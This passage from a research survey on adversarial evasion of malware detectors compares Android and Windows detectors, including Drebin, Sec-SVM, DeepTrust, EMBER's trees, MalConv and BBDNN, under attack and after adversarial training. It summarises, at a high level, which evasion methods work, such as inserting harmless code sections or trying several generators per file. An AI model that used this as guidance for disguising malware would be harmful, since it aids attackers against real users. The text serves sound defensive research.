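These failures come from the attackers' tools, so they are not evidence that the detectors are robust. Scano and colleagues' own attack makes smaller changes and avoids most of the failures. Using the target's scores and up to 40 queries, it evaded four detectors on 94% to 100% of the apps in one dataset. They put the range at 86% to 92% after allowing for broken apps. Before that adjustment, the attack evaded Sec-SVM on 96% of the apps and Drebin on 94%, so Sec-SVM was no harder to evade.

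### A public competition

When researchers compare their own attack or defence with others, the comparison may favour their own. A public competition reduces this bias by fixing the data, attacks and scoring in advance. *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* describes one that Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues set up for ELSA, a European project on safe and secure AI. It ended in April 2025 at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning.

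ELLIS's notice, *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, lists three tracks, and teams could enter any of them. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the rules in detail. All entrants trained on the same 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malware. In the first two tracks, a detector had to keep its false positive rate on 5,000 harmless apps at or below 1%, and was then tested on 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022.

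Track 1 tested attacks in feature space. Entrants had to use Drebin's features, and the training apps contained 1,461,078 of them. The attack was a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates sets of changes and favours those that lower the detector's score. It could add any feature but remove only those the rules allowed. The winner was the detector that caught the most malware after up to 100 changes.

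Track 2 tested attacks on the apps themselves. The attack used the same kind of search, but was limited to changes that still let the app build without errors. Entrants could choose their own features. Track 3 had no attacker and measured how well detectors kept up with newer apps.

The table shows the share of malware that each detector caught:

| Detector | No attack | 25 features changed | 50 | 100 | Altered apps (Track 2) |
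|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Random forest | 54.4% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% | Not tested |
| Boosted trees | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |

Drebin and Sec-SVM were the organisers' baselines. SVM-CB is a linear model that limits the weights of strings whose usefulness changes over time, and C-PCT is a neural network designed to preserve its earlier correct classifications when it is trained on new data. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested the two tree ensembles outside the competition. They also ran DeepTrust on Track 2 themselves because it was not an official entry there.

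Twenty-five changes cut Drebin's detection rate from 77.3% to 0.5%. Sec-SVM still detected 15.0% of the malware, so limiting its weights did help against the genetic algorithm, which has to find useful changes by trial and error. The tree ensembles have no gradient to exploit, but they did worse than Sec-SVM because the algorithm needs only their scores.

The ranking of the detectors again changed with the attack. C-PCT did much worse than Sec-SVM when the attack changed features directly, but caught three times as much malware when the attack had to produce buildable apps. In Track 3, which averages F1 over four test periods, plain Drebin came first with 0.793, then DeepTrust with 0.782 and Sec-SVM with 0.771.

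Apart from the baselines, only SVM-CB, C-PCT and DeepTrust met the false-alarm limit in Track 1. Some of the organisers had helped to develop SVM-CB and C-PCT.

### How DeepTrust works

DeepTrust won Track 1 with two neural networks that have the same layout. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained both on altered malware, but one much more heavily than the other. For that more heavily trained network, they also replaced the 0 and 1 labels with values partly based on a random forest's estimates.

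The detector checks an app in steps and stops as soon as one of them gives a verdict:

1. If the stronger network gives the app a score of at least 0.78, DeepTrust labels it malicious.
2. Otherwise the weaker network scores it, and a score of at least 0.5 also means "malicious".
3. If the weaker network's score is below 0.5, an anomaly detector, trained on that network's internal representation of harmless apps, determines whether its "benign" verdict stands.
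4. If that verdict does not stand, the stronger network's score decides after all, now with a threshold of 0.5.

An ordinary ensemble averages its members' scores, so an attacker can lower the average little by little. DeepTrust reports the score of only one of its two networks at a time, without revealing which. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that the networks represent apps so differently that changes which get an app past one may raise its score on the other.

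They tested the idea on simpler combinations of an ordinary network and a network trained on altered malware. With 25 changed features, the network trained on altered malware caught 31.4% of malware by itself, the average of the two networks caught 21.3%, and the stepwise combination caught 40.1%. With 100 changes, the figures were 10.0%, 5.8% and 10.6%, so the stepwise combination was barely better than the network trained on altered malware by itself.

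Some of the gain with 25 changes may come from the stepwise version flagging more apps overall. It flagged 1.7% of harmless apps, compared with 1.1% for the trained network alone and 0.5% for the average. Another pair of networks gives a fairer comparison, because the stepwise version had fewer false alarms than the trained network alone (1.2% against 1.6%). In that pair, the stepwise version caught about as much malware after 25 changes and somewhat more after 50 (21.1% against 17.6%). The order of checks therefore seems to help, but training on altered malware accounts for much of the improvement over an ordinary network.

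DeepTrust's scores under attack may also partly reflect how the competition's attack searches. Suppose a change lowers the stronger network's score from 0.80 to 0.77. The app has now passed the first step, but if the weaker network scores it 0.95, the score the attacker sees rises from 0.80 to 0.95. A search guided by this score would tend to discard the change, even though it brought the app closer to evading detection. The image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had looked robust for a similar reason.

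A proper test would therefore use an attack adapted to DeepTrust's design, with access to each network's score. The attack would have to work against both networks at once, which may well be harder than evading either alone. After 100 changes, the stronger network alone caught 12.4% of malware and the weaker 4.3%, compared with 19.9% for DeepTrust. These figures don't show how much of DeepTrust's lead would remain under an adapted attack.

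No such attack appears to have been published, although DeepTrust's code is public. Scano and colleagues, who include two of the competition's organisers, used the competition's data in 2026 but did not attack DeepTrust. Their results suggest that a detector can withstand one attack on real apps and still fail against a better one. On apps from that dataset, with 40 queries each, AdvDroidZero evaded Sec-SVM 33% of the time, while Scano and colleagues' attack evaded it 95% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about DeepTrust's 77.7% detection rate in Track 2, which is almost the same as its rate without an attack.

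## Controlled experiments on Windows detectors

The Android experiments mostly gave different models the same kind of input, a list of strings. Windows detectors take more varied input. Some use engineered features such as EMBER's, others use the raw bytes, and a few treat the file as an image. Their developers had also tested them on different files, with different attacks and thresholds, so nobody could rank them from the published results. Ponte and colleagues built EXE-Bench to make a ranking possible. They trained thirty detectors on the same files and measured each one's accuracy, performance on later files, robustness and speed.

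### How EXE-Bench measures robustness

Ponte and colleagues used the 749,986 programs they could still obtain from the 2017 EMBER collection, and trained on 80% of them. Only one of the 30 detectors, EMBER's boosted trees, uses engineered features. Five are neural networks that take the file itself as input: MalConv, BBDNN, two other networks that read bytes, and ResNet18, an image classifier that receives the file as a 256-by-256-pixel greyscale picture. The remaining 24 are smoothed versions of the four byte-reading networks, which classify a file by a vote over altered copies or pieces of it.

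The attacks change malware in three ways that should leave it working. They overwrite an obsolete part of the header, insert a block of about 4 KB, or copy in data from harmless programs, which can add megabytes. A genetic algorithm chooses the content using the target detector's scores, with at most 500 queries per file. Ponte and colleagues tested every altered file, including those that failed to evade their original target, on all the other detectors.

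The size of a change is its Levenshtein distance in bytes. Let $A_\epsilon$ be the set of altered files within $\epsilon$ bytes of their originals. The detection rate at that budget is the share of these files that detector $f$ still flags:

$$DR_\epsilon(f)=\frac{1}{|A_\epsilon|}\sum_{x'\in A_\epsilon}\mathbb{1}[f(x')=1].$$

Robustness is the area under this curve, divided by the largest change in the benchmark so that it lies between 0 and 1:

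$$R(f)=\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} DR_\epsilon(f)\,d\epsilon .$$

(The paper's printed formula divides by all altered files, whatever their size, which would make the curve rise with the budget. Its text describes the share given here.)

The integral gives every byte of budget the same weight, so large budgets dominate it and $R$ mostly measures how well a detector resists large additions. If the largest change is 5 MB, a detector whose curve is at 90% for budgets up to 50 KB and at 20% beyond that gets $0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.2 \approx 0.21$. A detector at 50% up to 50 KB and 80% beyond that gets about 0.80, although malware with small changes evades it far more often.

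The overall score is the plain average of four numbers,

$$S(f)=\frac{P(f)+T(f)+R(f)+I(f)}{4},$$

where $P$ is F1 on files from the training period, $T$ is the average F1 on files dated 2019 to 2022, and $I = e^{-t}$ for a detector that takes $t$ seconds per file on an ordinary processor.

| Detector | $P$ | $T$ | $R$ | $I$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
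| BBDNN | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDNN, vote over fixed-size pieces | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDNN, vote over copies with deletions | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| MalConv, vote over fixed-size pieces | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| ResNet18 on file images | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

For evasion, the relevant column is $R$ rather than the overall ranking, which gives every component equal weight. ResNet18 detects almost none of the altered malware, yet it outranks BBDNN with random deletion, which detects much more of it but takes about three seconds per file. Without the speed component, that version of BBDNN would rise from 22nd place to 4th. The temporal score is also skewed, since 43% of the later files carry dates from the first months of 2022, and malware authors can forge those dates.

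### Why the trees and BBDNN scored well

Ponte and colleagues credit the trees' result to the expert knowledge built into EMBER's features. This probably helps because copied data changes only some of those features: the file's size, byte counts, readable text and list of sections. The imported functions and most header fields stay the same, so a tree that splits on an imported function gives the same answer before and after. MalConv has no similarly unaffected features, because harmless content anywhere in the first two megabytes can activate its filters.

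ResNet18 failed against even the smallest changes. Cutting a file into rows of pixels puts unrelated bytes next to each other, so an image classifier gains nothing from looking at neighbouring pixels, and a solid block of new bytes disrupts the patterns it has learned.

BBDNN reads raw bytes too, but only the first 102,400 of them. Ponte and colleagues suggest that much of the copied content lands beyond that point. Adding megabytes there achieves nothing, yet $R$ gives those megabytes the most weight. This fits their observation that BBDNN overtakes the trees only after the attacker has added a few megabytes. If the explanation is right, BBDNN's score would be little evidence of how well it resists attacks on the first 100 KB of a file.

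A short window can't be the whole explanation, though. The two other byte-reading networks stop reading at 512,000 bytes, a quarter of MalConv's limit, and scored 0.01 and 0.06, below MalConv's 0.18. One of them had an F1 of only 0.78 even on unaltered files. Isolating the effect of window length would require training the same network with several window lengths.

Smoothing mostly failed to help. BBDNN's six smoothed versions scored between 0.45 and 0.62, and MalConv's between 0.05 and 0.14, all below the originals. Most smoothed versions of the other two networks improved slightly, but none exceeded 0.19. Copied data can fill whole pieces of a file, which the detector then counts as benign votes. In Gibert and colleagues' tests, voting over pieces had greatly improved MalConv's detection of altered malware. The size of the additions could explain the difference, because EXE-Bench did not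 penalise size and set its main attack to add as much as possible.

### What the benchmark leaves out

EXE-Bench's attackers see only the detector's scores and can make 500 queries. McFadden and colleagues' Android detectors also differed under black-box attacks, but most of those differences disappeared when the attacker had white-box access. A white-box attacker could use BBDNN's gradient, but none of EXE-Bench's attacks used it.

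The altered malware comes from 5,000 programs in EMBER's test set that a standard tool did not identify as packed. Ponte and colleagues left out packed files to avoid breaking them. They acknowledge that using files from the training period favours the detectors, which are most confident about those files. Malware that is packed, or newer than the training data, may be easier to disguise.

Pooling the attacks probably matters more. Attacking the smoothed detectors directly would have taken too much computing, so Ponte and colleagues directly attacked only the other six. If each of the six contributed equally, five-sixths of the altered files in the trees' test were designed to evade a neural network. Trees that caught only 20% of the files designed against them but 92% of the rest would still catch 80% overall. The leaderboard does not separate the two groups. The smoothed detectors were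 tested only on files designed to evade other detectors, so even their low scores may overstate their robustness.

Averaging also understates what an attacker with several methods could do. If ten attacks each evade a detector on a different tenth of the malware, the average detection rate is 90%, but an attacker who tries all ten always succeeds. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026), a study of multi-stage detectors, uses a stricter measure that counts a sample as missed if any of the attacks gets it through.

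### Attacks aimed directly at the trees

Several of the same researchers had already attacked EMBER's boosted trees and MalConv directly. In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) copied sections from harmless programs into 500 malicious ones, again with about 500 queries. They varied how heavily the search penalised larger additions.

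| Penalty on size | Trees: still detected | Average addition | MalConv: still detected | Average addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 14% | 1,227 KB | 4% | 935 KB |
| Moderate | 22% | 643 KB | 10% | 487 KB |
| Strong | 57% | 356 KB | 39% | 359 KB |

The trees did better than MalConv in every row of the table, as in EXE-Bench, but stayed well below 80%. Plausible reasons are that every attack in the table targeted the detector under test, and that the malware came from VirusTotal instead of EMBER's test set. The thresholds can't explain the gap, because a stricter limit on false alarms makes evasion easier, and EXE-Bench allows a false positive rate of only 1%, whereas Demetrio and colleagues allowed the trees 3.9%.

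Part of the trees' lead over MalConv comes from better detection of unaltered malware, of which the trees caught 95% and MalConv 69%. If the 500 test files were typical, the attack success rates were roughly 85% for the trees and 94% for MalConv in the first row, and 40% and 43% in the last. When the attack instead appended content to the file under the strong penalty, MalConv did better, still detecting 63% against the trees' 52%.

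Hiding the scores barely helped the defender. With only verdicts and 30 queries, the attack cut the tree-based detector's detection rate to 31%, though it added about 1 MB to each file. Adding random bytes had little effect, so the harmless content caused the evasion, and an attacker who can add plenty of it hardly needs to search.

### A dataset in which 98% of malware evades the trees

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, by David Košťál and Martin Jureček, reports the most lopsided result. Košťál and Jureček ran programs that automatically alter malware on two public collections, one sorted by family and one by type. Of the files that EMBER's 2018 trees had originally detected, 18,441 of 18,750 (98.35%) in the first collection and 23,239 of 25,204 (92.2%) in the second evaded them after being altered.

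The counting method explains much of the difference from EXE-Bench's results. Košťál and Jureček used six configurations of five generators and kept, for each file, the version with the lowest EMBER score. If six attacks each succeeded on an independent half of the files, at least one would succeed on 98.4% of them, while the average success rate would be only 50%. Real attacks overlap more than that, but taking the best of six always makes the attacker look stronger than taking an average does. Three of the six configurations also targeted EMBER directly. Where possible, Košťál and Jureček chose versions no more than one and a half times the original size; otherwise they accepted larger ones, up to 25 MB.

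The threshold helped the attacker too. Košťál and Jureček set it at 0.871, which kept false alarms below 0.1% for the 2017 version of the model, and did not recheck it for the 2018 version. At this setting, the trees detected only 42.1% of the unaltered malware in the first collection and 73.4% in the second. Many of the detected files must still have started well above the threshold, because most files in both collections scored near one end of the scale or the other.

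Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered files still worked. They chose generators whose changes should preserve behaviour, but they note that such tools sometimes produce faulty programs. One generator returned the same output for many different inputs, which they noticed and removed. Counting only working malware would therefore lower the evasion rate by an unknown amount. In the first collection, EMBER also detected 3,001 files after alteration that it had originally missed. Nearly all of these had been altered by a single generator that was not designed to evade EMBER.

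The newer EMBER2024 model, from Joyce and colleagues, was much harder to evade. It detected 97.6% of the unaltered malware in the first collection, and the generators that Košťál and Jureček ran against it seldom succeeded. They don't give a success rate, but they conclude that none of their generators could evade advanced detectors within reasonable limits on time and file size. Both versions of EMBER are boosted trees on engineered features. The newer one has more features and more recent training data, and the experiment doesn't show which of these made it harder to evade.

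### Features from the program's structure

Engineered features can be a flat list of numbers or a graph that records which functions call one another and how control passes between blocks of code. Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations*, trained boosted trees on EMBER features and a neural network on such graphs, using the same 9,508 Windows programs. They then altered the malware that the trees had detected.

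The attack succeeded against the trees on 99.1% of malware from the original sources and 98.4% of malware from newer ones, compared with 0.0% and 1.4% against the graph network. But the attack had searched only for changes that would evade the trees, and most of those changes do not change the graph. The six files that evaded the network all contained added harmless functions, which do change the graph. Bettaieb and colleagues therefore call the graph network's robustness uncertain and cite published attacks on control-flow graphs that they did not try.

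Their success rate against the trees is also far above what EXE-Bench's score of 0.80 would suggest. This attack, too, targeted the trees directly, and it could make more kinds of change than EXE-Bench's attacks, including replacing instructions with equivalent ones. The trees were also trained on less than a fiftieth as many files as those in EXE-Bench, which could have made them depend on a few easily altered features. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

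A test with an ordinary packer suggests that graph-based detectors have their own weaknesses. When Bettaieb and colleagues packed both malicious and harmless test programs, the graph network still flagged all the malware, but it also flagged most of the harmless programs. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malware and on harmless programs) fell to 52.8%, little better than guessing, while the trees still scored 94.7%. An operator using graphs to protect against evasion would have to deal with those false alarms. Extracting a graph also typically took about eight times as long as extracting EMBER's features.

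### Whether an attack on one detector works on another

Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, studied how adversarial samples transfer between three dissimilar detectors. The first was MalConv, and the second was a random forest that used only four groups of EMBER features, leaving out the header and imports. The third was ssdeep, a "fuzzy hash" that computes a short fingerprint for each part of a file and recognises near-copies of known files. Their attack rewrites or relocates a program's own instructions instead of copying in harmless data.

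| Target of the attack | MalConv | Random forest | ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 80% → 38% | 77% → 74% | 100% → 97% |
| Random forest | 84% → 84% | 60% → 46% | 100% → 96% |
| ssdeep | 81% → 81% | 85% → 75% | 100% → 17% |

The figures are the shares of malware detected before and after the attack. Each attack reduced detection most for the detector it targeted. The starting values differ between rows because the attack software could process different files for each target. The starting value of 100% for ssdeep means little because its database already contained the fingerprints of all the test files.

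Under direct attack, the forest missed 23% of the malware it had previously caught and MalConv missed 52%, but this doesn't establish which detector is more robust, because the attack on MalConv was white-box and the attack on the forest was black-box. The software also processed only 34% of the malware when it targeted the forest, compared with 82% for MalConv. Both detectors used thresholds that produced many false positives, with rates of 8.2% for MalConv and 11.6% for the forest on the larger set of files. On the files that remained for the attack on the forest, the forest flagged 46% of harmless programs before they were altered. Evasion would have been easier at thresholds with false positive rates low enough for practical use.

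Salman and colleagues conclude that attacks on one detector generally don't work well on others, but McFadden and colleagues' transferred attacks on Android detectors often succeeded. The Android detectors all took features from the same kinds of app content, and the attacker could keep adding code after each failed query. Salman and colleagues submitted fixed files to detectors with very different inputs. Their changes were also small when the target was MalConv or the forest, and most of those files stayed within 10% of the original.

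Large additions seem to transfer better. In Košťál and Jureček's second collection, a generator that targeted MalConv lowered EMBER's scores the most. It copies harmless sections into files, and it enlarged the files by more than 1,000% on average. Attacks designed against networks may be weak against trees when they add little, but not necessarily when they add megabytes, so it is harder to say how much the pooled attacks inflated the trees' score in EXE-Bench.

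Salman and colleagues also combined their three detectors by majority vote. On a common set of 606 malicious and 101 harmless files, the vote caught 94.4% of malware with one false alarm. It caught 94.7% after the attack on the forest, but only 76.4% after the attack on MalConv and 54.3% after the attack on ssdeep. Once malware evades one detector, the vote catches it only if both of the others flag it, and MalConv and the forest each missed about a quarter of the malware even when the files were unaltered. None of the attacks targeted the vote.

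### Trees against deep networks

EXE-Bench can't separate the effect of trees from the effect of features, because its only tree ensemble is also its only detector with engineered features. Gimenez and colleagues did separate them, and found that an ordinary neural network withstood their attacks slightly more often than boosted trees using the same EMBER features. They also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a file according to the most similar training files. The attacks always evaded it when it used EMBER features, but it withstood 93.5% of them when it used 40 hand-picked features.

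Training data can matter as much. Košťál and Jureček trained new boosted trees in EMBER's feature format on unaltered files from each of their collections. Their altered malware evaded the new trees 26.1% of the time in the first collection and 72.9% in the second, while it evaded the original trees, which have the same model class and feature format, more than 90% of the time. The new trees are not necessarily robust, because the generators had not targeted them and the training data may have included the originals of some test files.

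In these experiments, boosted trees on EMBER features usually lose less detection than MalConv when an attacker copies in harmless content. In EXE-Bench they also beat every other network except BBDNN, which practically tied with them. This isn't enough to conclude that trees resist evasion better than deep networks in general, and a determined attacker who targets EMBER's older trees directly can get most malware past them. A fair comparison of the two model types would train trees and a network on the same features and files, set both to the same false positive rate, attack each directly, and count only altered programs that still run.

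## Experiments that train detectors on evasive samples

Most detectors in the experiments above learned only from unaltered programs. In adversarial training, developers also attack their own detector, label the evasive samples as malware and retrain the detector on them. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, call it a primary defence against evasion, and McFadden and colleagues count it among the few defences that have consistently worked in experiments. Developers can use it with almost any detector, because it changes the training data, not the form of the model.

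### How the training works

Adversarial training looks for the detector parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a training program, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the detector with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ the loss, a measure of the detector's error. $\Delta(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the developers think an attacker could make. The inner maximisation simulates an attack by finding the version of each malicious program with the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average of these highest losses.

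Training changes the detector's parameters, so the old evasive samples may no longer be the hardest for it to detect, and developers have to search for new ones. Some search at every training step. Others attack the finished detector, add the samples that evade it to the training data, retrain it, and repeat the process.

In the toy example, the malware evaded detection by adding four common libraries, which lowered its score from 3 to −1. If the developers add this version to the training data, retraining might raise the bias from −2 to 0. The altered malware then scores 1 and the detector flags it, while the honest messaging app with five libraries scores 0 and still passes. If the attacker then adds a fifth library, the malware has the same features as the honest app, so the detector must flag both or neither. More training can't solve this, but adding a new feature that differs between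 the two apps could.

The method also protects only against changes that the developers put in $\Delta(x)$. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) that the method assumes the defender knows what family of attacks to expect. In their trial, training on files with 15 altered bytes lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to below 90%. The inner search is also usually incomplete, because trying every combination of changes would take too long, so the detector never trains on the evasive versions that the search misses.

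### Which training choices matter

Developers must choose which attack supplies the samples, how much the attack may change the malware, and how many altered samples to use. Bostani and colleagues built Rubik, a framework that varies these choices together with the model, the features and the data. They trained more than 1,000 Android detectors over more than six months, but covered only about 4% of the possible combinations.

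The study compared a linear SVM, a single decision tree and a deep neural network, using either 10,000 of Drebin's strings or RAMDA's 379 features. Two of the training attacks, PGD and JSMA, were artificial because they changed features directly, whether or not a working app could have the resulting features. The other two, EvadeDroid and the greedy attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, were realistic and copied in code from harmless apps. All the final tests used the realistic attacks.

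Some detectors catch more altered malware than others even before this training, so Bostani and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v} \times 100,$$

where $R_v$ and $R_h$ are the percentages of altered malware caught before and after adversarial training. A detector that improves from 60% to 80% scores 50.

Training on evasive samples reduced the neural network's accuracy much less than that of the simpler models. When PGD could change up to 100 features during training, the SVM's F1 on unaltered apps fell from 86.1 to 72.6 with Drebin's features. The network's F1 stayed at about 89 with up to 80 changes. Using more evasive samples often made the network more robust with little loss of accuracy, while the SVM became more robust but lost a lot of accuracy.

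The feature set also mattered. Of 20 networks trained on JSMA samples, 17 scored above 50 against the greedy attack when they used RAMDA's features, compared with 12 when they used Drebin's. Bostani and colleagues think training can cover more of the weak spots when there are fewer features.

In these experiments, robustness was not reliably linked to a smooth decision boundary. When the limit on changes was raised from 50 to 55, a decision tree's robustness dropped from 58.1% to 18.8%, although the roughness of its boundary hardly changed. A better sign of robustness was whether the training samples had changes in the same features that the attacker later changed.

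Earlier studies had concluded that realistic evasive samples make detectors more robust than artificial ones do. Rubik's results depend on the features. The table gives the robustness that the neural network gained from training:

| Features | Training samples | Changes allowed | Against greedy attack | Against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Artificial (JSMA) | 50 | 59.3% | 48.4% |
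| Drebin | Greedy attack | 50 | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| Drebin | Artificial (JSMA) | 80 | 36.3% | 50.9% |
| Drebin | EvadeDroid | 80 | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| RAMDA | Artificial (JSMA) | 90 | 47.8% | 61.0% |
| RAMDA | Greedy attack | 90 | 63.2% | 31.0% |
| RAMDA | Artificial (JSMA) | 50 | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| RAMDA | EvadeDroid | 50 | 86.0% | 84.8% |

With Drebin's features, training the network on samples from the greedy attack protected it against that attack but hardly at all against EvadeDroid, while training on artificial samples helped against both. With RAMDA's features, training on EvadeDroid's samples gave the best protection against both attacks. EvadeDroid tries additions at random, so its samples probably cover much of the space of RAMDA's 379 features but little of the space of Drebin's 10,000.

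Training on realistic samples also reduced the simpler models' accuracy less. With RAMDA's features, the SVM's F1 fell from 71.3 to 70.9 after training on greedy samples and to 51.8 after training on PGD samples. However, training on PGD samples made the SVM about twice as robust against the greedy attack.

Building a realistic sample takes more than 200 seconds, compared with less than a tenth of a second for an artificial one. Bostani and colleagues cut this to about one second by calculating in advance how each change affects the features. Even so, a single pass through the training data could take 15 hours.

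They also name four mistakes that researchers make when they evaluate adversarial training:

- Some compare only the final detection rates, which ignores how robust each detector was before training.
- Some assume that an attacker with perfect knowledge is the worst case. EvadeDroid knows nothing about the detector's internals, yet it often did better than the white-box greedy attack against networks trained on PGD samples, because it could make different changes.
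- Some rely on repeated runs to remove the effect of chance. Bostani and colleagues consider this impractical in large studies and recommend fixing the random seed, the number that determines all random choices in training.
- Some treat altered malware as realistic because it still works, even if ordinary cleaning would remove the changes.

The advice about seeds is debatable, because fixing a seed makes a result reproducible without testing whether another seed would change it. For instance, the decision tree's sudden drop in robustness may be an accident of one training run.

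### Training on a wider range of evasions

McFadden and colleagues hardened the seven Android detectors that REPLICANT had easily evaded, and ran the experiment with ten seeds. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new white-box REPLICANT policy against the current detector, then retrained the detector on all the evasive samples the policy had produced during its training. They gave the attack more training in later rounds because evasive samples became harder to find. For comparison, they hardened a second copy of each detector with samples from the greedy attack.

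They then ran white-box versions of both attacks against both copies, using malware from the two years after the training data. The table gives the attack success rates. Its last column gives F1 on unaltered apps in the first month, before and after training on REPLICANT's samples.

| Detector | REPLICANT attack, trained on REPLICANT | REPLICANT attack, trained on greedy | Greedy attack, trained on REPLICANT | Greedy attack, trained on greedy | First-month F1 |
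|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (Drebin) | 9.8% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 81.7 → 73.7 |
| Sec-SVM | 8.9% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 49.3% | 78.7 → 60.8 |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 7.8% | 83.3 → 81.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 13.6% | 79.4 → 80.1 |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 86.9% | 14.0% | 19.6% | 80.9 → 79.6 |
| HCC | 18.2% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 46.6% | 82.3 → 81.7 |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 86.4% | 8.8% | 12.2% | 76.8 → 65.9 |
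| Average | 9.9% | 62.4% | 16.3% | 35.6% | 80.4 → 74.8 |

Training on REPLICANT's samples worked against both attacks, although the greedy attack still succeeded against HCC about half the time. Training on the greedy attack's samples was much less reliable. It left the random forest and DRMD fairly robust against that attack, but REPLICANT still evaded them with about 80% of malware.

McFadden and colleagues attribute this difference to the variety of the samples. The greedy attack's samples keep using the same few code fragments, so a detector trained on them may stop relying on the features of those fragments but remain vulnerable to other fragments. REPLICANT's samples include the many combinations it tries as it learns. A larger number of samples may also have helped.

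The average loss of 5.6 points in F1 comes almost entirely from three detectors. Sec-SVM lost about 18 points, DRMD 11 and the ordinary SVM 8, while the other four changed by 1.5 points or less. That fits Rubik's finding that linear models lose more from this training than deep networks do.

The random forest had the lowest attack success rates and lost little accuracy, but neither attack was designed for trees.

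### When the attacker gains new code fragments

In these tests, the attackers could use only fragments that had been available during training, but real attackers can copy code from any harmless app they find. McFadden and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, this time holding half of the fragments back from training and then giving that half to the attacker in steps.

Doubling the attacker's supply of fragments removed most of the benefit of 15 rounds of training. When the attacker had only the fragments used in training, REPLICANT succeeded on 8.7% of malware against detectors hardened with its own samples. With the full set, it succeeded on 91.3%. Against detectors hardened with greedy samples, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

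The old and new fragments served the same kind of attack, in which an attacker adds pieces of harmless apps to malware. The detectors had evidently become less sensitive to the particular features in the training fragments but not to harmless content in general. Similarly, training the toy detector against one list of libraries may shrink the weights of those libraries to 0, while a library missing from the list keeps its weight of −1. Monotone detectors such as those of Gimenez and colleagues don't have this problem with additions, because their constraint covers every feature, whether or not a known attack uses it.

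McFadden and colleagues conclude that developers must keep training detectors on new kinds of changes to malware as attackers learn to make them. This helps only if developers find out about those changes early enough. The experiment also doesn't show how robust detectors would remain if an attacker learned to disguise or remove malicious features.

### Keeping the robustness through monthly updates

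Regularly retraining a detector to counter drift can undo its adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues followed the seven detectors for up to three years. They updated some versions every month, using active learning with 400 newly labelled apps each time.

| Version | Average F1 | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
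| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| The same, with new evasive samples each month | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly updates restored much of the accuracy lost to drift, but they raised the attack success rate against hardened detectors from almost zero to about 20%. A likely reason is that the new apps were unaltered. Among unaltered apps, harmless content is evidence that an app is harmless, so retraining tends to make the detector rely on it again.

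McFadden and colleagues ran one round of REPLICANT on each month's new malware and added the evasive samples to the update. This brought attack success back below 1%, and F1 was almost as high as with ordinary updates.

However, the attackers in this test kept using policies from the original training period no matter how often the detector changed, and they gained no new fragments during the three years. When McFadden and colleagues trained a new policy against the hardened detectors in the earlier test, it succeeded on 9.9% of malware, so the figures below 1% probably understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

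### Testing published defences with a stronger attack

A detector can also seem robust because the attack used to test it is weak. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) investigated this for eight Android detectors. The most prominent was PAD, which Li, Cui and colleagues introduced in 2023.

PAD combines a malware detector with a second detector that looks for evasive inputs. If the second detector doesn't flag an app, PAD keeps the malware detector's label. If it flags an app that the malware detector labels benign, PAD returns "not sure". An operator can send such apps to an analyst or treat them all as malware.

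During training, the simulated attacker has to get past both detectors. The inner step therefore looks for the altered app $x'$ that maximises

$$F(x') - \lambda\, g(x'),$$

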